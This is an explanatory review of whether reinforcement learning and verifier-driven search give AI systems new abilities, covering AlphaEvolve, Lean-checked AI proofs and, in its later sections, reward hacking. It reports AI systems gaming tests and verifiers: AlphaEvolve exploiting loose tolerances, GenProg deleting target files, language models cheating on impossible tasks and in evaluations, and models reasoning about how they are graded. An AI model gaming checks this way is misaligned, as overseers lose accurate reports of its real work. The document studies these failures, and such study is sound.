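Under GRPO's normalised advantages, a run restricted to failures would have had zero gradient and learned nothing. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward of −1 for each wrong answer. Without normalisation, this reward makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifts probability to other answers, some of which may be correct. The zero gradient therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. Ruling out eight answers among billions would achieve little by itself, so the method presumably works because the model learns to avoid whole kinds of mistakes, or because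 correct answers were not very rare to begin with.

A model can also reach new solutions by getting better at individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. It completes the chain about once in 56 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model completes the chain about once in 194 attempts, and has a 73 per cent chance of doing so within 256. It can now solve the long problem, although it has learned no new kind of step and was never rewarded for solving that problem.

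This may explain why the results look better for agents, which act over many turns, for example by searching for documents or using a computer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained with three algorithms, including ordinary GRPO with a reward only for the final outcome, stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), on one category of tasks, the trained agent was slightly worse than its base model with one attempt but 4 points better with 64 attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. On simpler tasks in the same study, the models differed little.

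These studies show that a plain correctness reward can sometimes extend what a model solves in practice. They are still compatible with the claim that the largest and clearest expansions have come from changing the reward or adding outside information. DELTA's model went from zero to 100 per cent. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, the best teacher-guided method finished 10 points above ordinary GRPO at 256 attempts for both models tested, while GRPO's gains over the base models were 2.2 and 3.9 points. An exception is the experiments by Cai and colleagues, where ordinary RLVR raised one 8-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, more than their own method did. However, the 12.2 per cent is another of the suspiciously low starting scores.

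### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, although Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. A larger base model has more knowledge and more partial skills for a reward to build on, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

*KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, which has about 106 billion parameters, to search for information. The trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen, and the paper treats this as evidence of new abilities. But sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. A base model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models.

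Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Ring-Zero*, training a trillion-parameter base model without human-written solutions. They report two phases. In the first, which they call discovery, the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose. In the second, longer phase, that number levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. They designed the first stage of training to strengthen useful tokens that the base model rarely produced and that standard algorithms may neglect.

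The two phases could explain some of the conflicting results, because a study may find expansion if it measures a model early in training and none if it measures later. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0 to 73.3 per cent during training, then fell to 66.7 by the end.

Even Tang and colleagues describe discovery as unlocking pathways that were dormant in the base model, rather than creating abilities from nothing. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, but we can't tell from a solution alone whether reinforcement learning supplied the decisive ability or the base model would have solved the problem with enough attempts.

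## Program and proof search against automatic verifiers

Open problems in mathematics are a good place to look for novelty because nobody knows the answers when the search begins. A correct solution is H-creative in Boden's sense, regardless of which part of a system's training made it possible. Many of these problems also have fast verifiers, since a computer can often check in seconds a construction that people have failed to find for decades.

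### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch improved the best known answer to one such problem in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the system in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It looks for a program that builds a good solution, by repeating four steps:

1. Take two programs from an archive, favouring high scorers, and put them in a prompt with the better one last.
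2. Ask a language model to write a further improved version.
3. Run the new program and let the verifier score its output. Discard the program if it crashes, takes too long or breaks a rule.
4. Store the program and its score in the archive.

FunSearch never changes its language model's parameters, so all its progress is stored in its archive of programs. It divides the archive into several separate populations, which stops one early success from taking over. It periodically empties the weaker half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the others.

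One problem FunSearch worked on concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many lists as possible without including three whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 obey the rule, but adding 22 breaks it because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. For n = 8, the largest collection previously known had 496 of the 6,561 possible lists. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. A computer can confirm this by checking only about 22 million triples.

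*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop with stronger language models. FunSearch evolved one short function and needed about a million proposals, while AlphaEvolve can edit files hundreds of lines long and often needs only thousands. Its archive combines separate populations with a grid in the style of MAP-Elites.

### One multiplication fewer

Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, normally takes the four multiplications ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Similar savings exist for matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, by treating each as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks and using the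 same method to multiply the blocks.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices that uses 48 scalar multiplications and also works when the entries are themselves matrix blocks. For the previous 56 years, the best known method that met these conditions used 49.

A method with R multiplications forms R products. Product r multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries, with weights u, by a weighted sum of the second's, with weights v. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products, with weights w. The method is correct if, for every choice of an entry i from the first matrix, j from the second and k from the answer,

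u₁ᵢv₁ⱼw₁ₖ + u₂ᵢv₂ⱼw₂ₖ + … + u_Rᵢv_Rⱼw_Rₖ = tᵢⱼₖ,

where tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if entry k of the answer includes the product of i and j, and 0 otherwise. For 4-by-4 matrices this gives 16³ = 4,096 equations, and a method with 48 products has 2,304 weights with which to satisfy them.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for these weights. The verifier ran each program from several random starting points, rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, and checked the equations exactly. A program's score depended on the smallest R it reached and on the share of runs that reached it. The share gave the search some guidance while R stayed the same. Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known R for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and fell short for 2.

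### Loopholes in the verifier

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved it on about 20 per cent. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) then tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved it in several. For some problems, it also turned solutions for a few sizes into a formula that works for every size.

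Some of AlphaEvolve's high scores came from faults in the verifiers. In one problem, the researchers wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Their first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners at almost the same point, so the distances to them differed by less than that tolerance.

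The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would accept one that passes through a wall between those moments. Georgiev and colleagues therefore based the score only on the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem. Closing such loopholes took considerable human effort, including replacing rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic.

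### From constructions to proofs

A method with 48 multiplications proves that 48 are enough, but proving that 47 are too few requires an argument about every possible method. A proof checker such as Lean can verify such an argument by testing whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and previous steps.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent. An average result took roughly three hours of computing at the level of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost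 all the results came from one agent with a single prompt.

Strassen's method multiplies n-by-n matrices in time proportional to about n^2.807, and AlphaEvolve's would lower the exponent to 2.792. Mathematicians had already reached about 2.371 by other means. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) recounts that the October release lowered the exponent to 2.25 plus any positive amount, however small, with a proof in Lean. A search through fixed-size tables of weights could not have established this, because the theorem covers matrices of every size.

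### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The best previous algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

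In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The 1.307ⁿ algorithm is compatible with this, since 1.307ⁿ is about 2^(0.386n). A refutation needs an exponent that grows more slowly than n itself, so that the exponent divided by n eventually falls below any positive c. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's exponent as at most a constant times

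n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor after n shrinks to zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.19 for 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store. The hypothesis is still false, because it is about what happens as n grows without limit. Szeider also found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

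*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens and found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, although these proofs no longer establish it. For instance, the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

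### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that turn vectors into vectors and respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that an operator on complex vectors with finitely many coordinates always maps some line into itself.

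When there are infinitely many coordinates, an operator may not map any line into itself. For example, the operator that turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) maps no line into itself. It does have a larger invariant subspace, the set of all vectors that begin with 0. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, and a bounded operator never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

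The subspace must also be closed, meaning it contains every vector it comes arbitrarily close to. Without this requirement, it is easy to show that the answer is yes. For an operator T and any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x, ... form an invariant subspace. This subspace cannot fill the whole space, but it may come arbitrarily close to every vector. A counterexample is an operator for which this happens for every nonzero x.

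Per Enflo and Charles Read built such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but not necessarily of angle. The Hilbert space case stayed open until Claude constructed one. The argument is five pages long, and its formal version is 3,753 lines of Lean. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three checkers. When the site deleted the requirement that subspaces be closed, Lean correctly rejected the proof. The result contradicts two 2023 papers that argued for the opposite answer.

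### Thirty-two problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with internal Claude models.

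According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Their share of the October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372). Most of the results therefore establish general statements, although a program can search for counterexamples by testing many candidates. Even a counterexample can require a long argument, since no program could test Claude's operator by trying every vector.

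It is hard to tell from these counts how often the systems fail. OpenAI's model produced no result for more than 90 per cent of its assigned problems. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open.

### What a proof checker leaves free

Woolley and Stanley's image search rewarded resemblance to a finished picture. A proof checker instead applies a standard of correctness fixed by its designer, without comparing the proof to an expected answer. It accepts a proof that borrows from a distant field or takes a strange detour, as long as every step is valid.

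The verifier also gives the search no guidance, since it rejects a proof that goes wrong only in its last line just as it rejects a page of nonsense. Blind search would be hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols. The guidance has to come mostly from the language model, which has learned from human mathematics what steps tend to work.

A checker helps indirectly by accepting lemmas, the smaller theorems on which a proof depends. The search can build on an accepted lemma without the risk that an error in it will invalidate the rest of the proof. Lemmas are thus stepping stones that the designer doesn't have to list in advance. However, the checker doesn't assess whether a lemma is useful.

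Lean also lets a proof define new objects, so a search can introduce a concept that nobody has used before without changing the axioms or the rules of inference. In Boden's terms, the mathematician's conceptual space may change even though the formal space of possible proofs does not. The axioms and the theorem determine which proofs of a given length are valid, just as the maze determined the best routes through it, so the only difficulty is finding one. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that if P equalled NP, a computer could find any reasonably short formal proof efficiently.

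### What people still supplied

People posed the problems, and they or their models had to state them in a formal language. Left to Solve, a site that invites AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems but has Lean statements for only 1,939. Good statements depend on definitions that others have written. The formal version of one October result, about the Riemann zeta function, needs only nine lines because the function was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

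Other fields have less to build on. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short theorem whose main argument Claude could formalise without much trouble. The hard part was showing that a computer can combine some simple operations in a reasonable time, which Fortnow had left out of his written proof because it was so obvious.

An error in the formal statement can make a valid proof worthless. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Lean could not detect this because the paper is not part of its input.

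Human methods contributed too. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, drew on years of work by the Spanish researchers Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes their role. According to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), OpenAI amended its announcement to acknowledge the two researchers, who say the method is theirs.

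It is harder to say where a sense of importance comes from. djbinder's ranking bases it on the papers that mathematicians write. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs, using criteria such as fame, reach across fields and practical impact. Models can rank problems this way, but people chose the criteria and wrote most of the mathematics the models learned from. The ranking also doesn't affect the verifier, which gives the same reward for a famous theorem as for a trivial one.

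### New answers and new concepts

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run behaviour in changing systems. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative. They look like a clear case of combinational creativity.

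The zeta function result goes a little further. It establishes a region containing none of the function's zeros that mathematicians had not expected to establish without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues write that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular factors, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper also seems to draw on distant fields. Its references include several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, though a reference list is weak evidence of where an idea came from.

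Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, judged that existing methods stayed mostly at the combinational or exploratory level. Their survey cannot settle the matter, because it classified methods by how they work and came before the results of 2026. Fortnow still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI will not invent on its own. But he recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from checking the details of his proofs, and had not imagined it finding the proofs itself.

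Whether a new technique becomes a new concept depends partly on whether anyone can understand and reuse it. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. Two results that earn the full reward from a proof checker differ greatly by this standard. The operator without invariant subspaces fits in five pages, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation within days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Novaknown reports that nobody can yet explain why it works.

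Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them. Some have already started. Leech and colleagues note that a later paper builds on the zeta function result. This suggests that the searches produced reusable techniques as well as answers. But the systems worked on problems that people had posed, so even complete success could not show whether they would have thought of a problem that opens up a field.

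### When each test is slow or costly

Testing FunSearch's million proposals was practical because a computer could check each one quickly. If each test were a day-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would take more than 2,700 years.

Experiments are also noisy. If two drugs differ in effect by half a unit, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, researchers need about 32 measurements of each drug before the difference is twice its standard error. Selecting the best of many candidates makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 equally good drugs, each measured once, the top scorer will look about 3.2 units better than average through luck alone. A search that selects candidates by such scores will favor lucky measurements, much as AlphaEvolve's early verifiers rewarded rounding errors.

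*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to get more out of each experiment. A language model proposes candidates, and a statistical model trained on earlier results predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses these predictions to choose which candidates to test. One simple rule is to rank candidates by the predicted score plus the uncertainty. A molecule with a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 3 would get 10, so it would be tested before one with a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which would get 8.5. Even if the more uncertain molecule scores badly, the result improves the statistical model.

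After 200 evaluations on an antibody design task, this method reached a binding energy 18.2 per cent lower than a language model that only reflected on its own results (lower is better). On a task with several goals for each molecule, it scored about 62 per cent higher than the language model alone and 63 per cent higher than a conventional statistical search. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the language model with statistical search, because a language model can't reliably judge a molecule's real properties and a statistical search may never reach unusual candidates.

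*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) gave AI agents 40 datasets with no question to answer and no verifier to score their findings, and allowed them 40 runs of code on each. The agents had to decide what was worth investigating and how much the evidence supported. Analysing data on dyslexia, for example, an agent could safely report slower reading but would need much more evidence to claim that a second language made the difficulty worse. Agents using the paper's method kept a written record of rival hypotheses and gaps in the evidence, and their findings beat those of the closest competing method on 31 of the 40 datasets. The researchers used another language model to judge which findings were valuable.

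## Unintended solutions: novelty that satisfies the reward but not the designer

AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaEvolve's bunched polygon corners surprised the people who set up the searches. The first was a strong move, while the second exploited a loose tolerance in the verifier, but the difference did not show in either score. A search keeps whatever scores well, so it can find unforeseen faults in the reward as well as unforeseen good solutions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate scores well on the specified reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Recognising it takes information that the reward lacks, usually from a person who looks at the result.

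### Falling creatures and a robot that walked on its elbows

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprise from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. These were the best of 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often it happens.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. The reward was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and reached high speeds by falling over. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims treated this as a fault and gave each creature time to topple before measuring its speed.

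Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and two reward functions in a row had loopholes. The first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were motionless towers. The second rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some scores rose almost tenfold. The high-scoring creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air without any jump.

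GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, rewards a candidate for each test it passes. In one evaluation, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the reward measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score. The researchers called these results faults and rewrote the tests or banned the behaviour.

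Two cases involving MAP-Elites are harder to classify. In the first, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box with the gripper so that the impact forced the fingers open and they held the box firmly. In the second, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk fast, and the descriptor recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the cell for zero contact on all six feet would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

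Lehman and colleagues list the gripper among results that exploit faults in simulations or hardware, and the elbow walk among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Both searches got round a restriction in a way that nobody had considered, but the two groups had different purposes, neither of which was part of the reward. The first group wanted to see what an arm could do without grasping, while the second was collecting gaits for robots with damaged legs. An engineer with a broken gripper motor would have welcomed the gripper result, and someone who needed the robot to carry a camera on its back would have rejected the elbow walk.

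### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which scores what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the search receives. Let J₁(π) be the average total that a policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) its total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

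J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition does not assume that the search ever reaches the best policy.

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. One proxy gives reward for a clean attic and a clean bedroom, and a second gives reward only for a clean attic.

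| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic-and-bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1, while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any gain on this proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall.

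That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise. The proxy rises from 0 to 0.5, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the search may use any randomized policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. To see why, suppose the cleaning robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The true reward is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and the proxy is p₁ + p₂. If all three probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the robot can raise p₁ by 0.01 and lower p₃ by 0.02, which raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. Whenever two linear scores weight their terms in different proportions, some small step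 improves one and worsens the other. The same argument applies to larger problems, because the total reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't prevent hacking, because switching between two of them can still raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Nontrivial unhackable pairs of reward functions are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, as it is for a robot that never acts at random. Even then, a small difference in values can determine whether a pair is hackable. If cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives the same reward for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth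 only 2.5.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a reward can count as hackable even when the loss is small or a search is unlikely to find the behavior that causes it. The step above left the owner worse off by a hundredth of a room. The definition also includes harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent could, in principle, neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but nobody would expect it to discover this while learning to wash dishes.

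*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For example, a robot whose reference policy is to clean each room half the time earns an average true reward of 1.5. Maximising the attic-and-bedroom proxy guarantees at least 2, so the owner gains. Maximising the attic-only proxy may leave the other rooms dirty and earn only 1.

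### Reward hacking in language models

Language models that learn to program are, like GenProg, scored by tests that people write. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models take shortcuts in multi-step tasks that require tools. It compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. Both models faced the same tasks, so the difference is good evidence that reinforcement learning contributed, at least in this model family. The survey warns against pooling such rates across benchmarks, because they depend on the task and on whether a model can inspect the tests.

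Another way to measure hacking is to set impossible tasks. No honest solution can pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No warning | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
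| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every comparison. The warning reduced hacking in three of the four cases, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks when told not to. All these rates come from situations in which honest work must fail, so they are weak evidence of how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks.

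Newer models do not always hack less. In July 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported on an OpenAI model's evaluation by METR, which measures AI systems' abilities. Cheating makes a model's honest abilities harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. The card adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

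*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked hacking as it developed during training. The researchers rewarded models with scores from a language model judge that they had given a known bias, for example towards answers that praise themselves, and measured real quality with a clean judge. In the runs where hacking appeared, the clean score eventually fell or levelled off while the biased score kept climbing. The hacking models also did worse on standard benchmarks than models trained without the bias. No hacking appeared in two settings, and the researchers suspect that the behaviour the judge favoured was too rare for the model to discover.

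It is hard to predict when reward hacking will begin. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the onset varied widely even between repeats of the same training run, and that the initial hacking rate did not determine it. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller training runs and predicts the onset in larger or different ones. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent. They also used the simulator to find task orders that allowed 96.6 per cent more training before hacking began. Reordering the tasks gives developers more useful training from a flawed reward, but does not fix the reward.

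### Whether diversity finds loopholes or exposes them

A search for variety could make reward hacking worse, because exploring more of the space of behaviours also finds more loopholes. But it also gives people different solutions to compare. Suppose a MAP-Elites grid has 1,000 cells, and the best scorer in five of them exploits a fault in the reward. The full grid contains those five exploits and 995 legitimate solutions. A search for the single highest score may find only one exploit, but if that exploit scores highest, the designer gets no other solution to compare it with.

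An experiment with a six-legged robot shows how useful an archive of alternative solutions can be. Researchers evolved an archive of gaits in simulation, then damaged a real robot and let it try some of them. It found a working gait in under two minutes. The trials supplied information that the simulation lacked. The same procedure should help if some gaits exploit an error in the simulator, because those would fail on the real robot and it could try others.

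Some researchers look for loopholes on purpose, and finding many different faults is more useful to a developer than finding the same one repeatedly. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) tests the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL26. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept converging on a few ways to score, so the researchers trained a population of attackers, one after another, to find different ones. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly uses quality-diversity methods and novelty search to find varied situations in which a trained policy fails.

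In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a reward for low mechanical stress. The search produced brakes that applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The solution would have destroyed a real aircraft, but it accidentally exposed a fault in the simulator. Feldt went on to propose evolution as a tool for finding software bugs, helping to start this kind of testing.

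More exploration may also do harm by leading to more hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played a series of text games that could be hacked, and remembered earlier games. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three often played several games before they found the hack, and then almost always used it again. This fits with the two settings in which the biased judge's weakness was too rare to find. The evidence is indirect, however, because neither experiment varied the amount of exploration on its own.

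Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, proposed a more direct test. They would give MAP-Elites a list of cells to fill with good solutions and a list of forbidden cells, then see whether it could fill the listed cells without ever finding a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one. In a simpler version, novelty search would collect as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall.

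Whether an archive preserves the intended solutions depends on its descriptor. If Krcah had sorted his jumping creatures by height, the long poles would have filled the cells for tall creatures without replacing the short jumpers. Sorting by number of blocks could have put a pole and a real jumper in the same cell, where the higher-scoring pole would have replaced the jumper. The designer has to choose the descriptor before knowing what the exploits will look like. Someone also has to inspect the archive, and at ten seconds a cell, Mouret and Clune's 512 by 512 grid would take a person 30 days without sleep.

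### Unpredictability and control in open-ended systems

Reward hacking involves a gap between what the designer wants and what the reward measures. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search widens this gap and adds a second one. In ordinary optimisation, the designer tries to turn a goal directly into a reward. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions from which something good might emerge, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction and happened to produce human intelligence. The second gap appears when the search produces agents that learn, because they can acquire aims that differ from what the search selected for. Hunger helped human ancestors survive, but it can make people ill where food is plentiful.

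Ecoffet and colleagues do not think designers should always try to close these gaps. Much of what people value most, such as art and justice, exists because humans do more than maximise their number of descendants. Tighter control over a search could prevent similar surprises. The evidence on whether anyone can steer such a process is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the country's wildlife and left the pest unharmed. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

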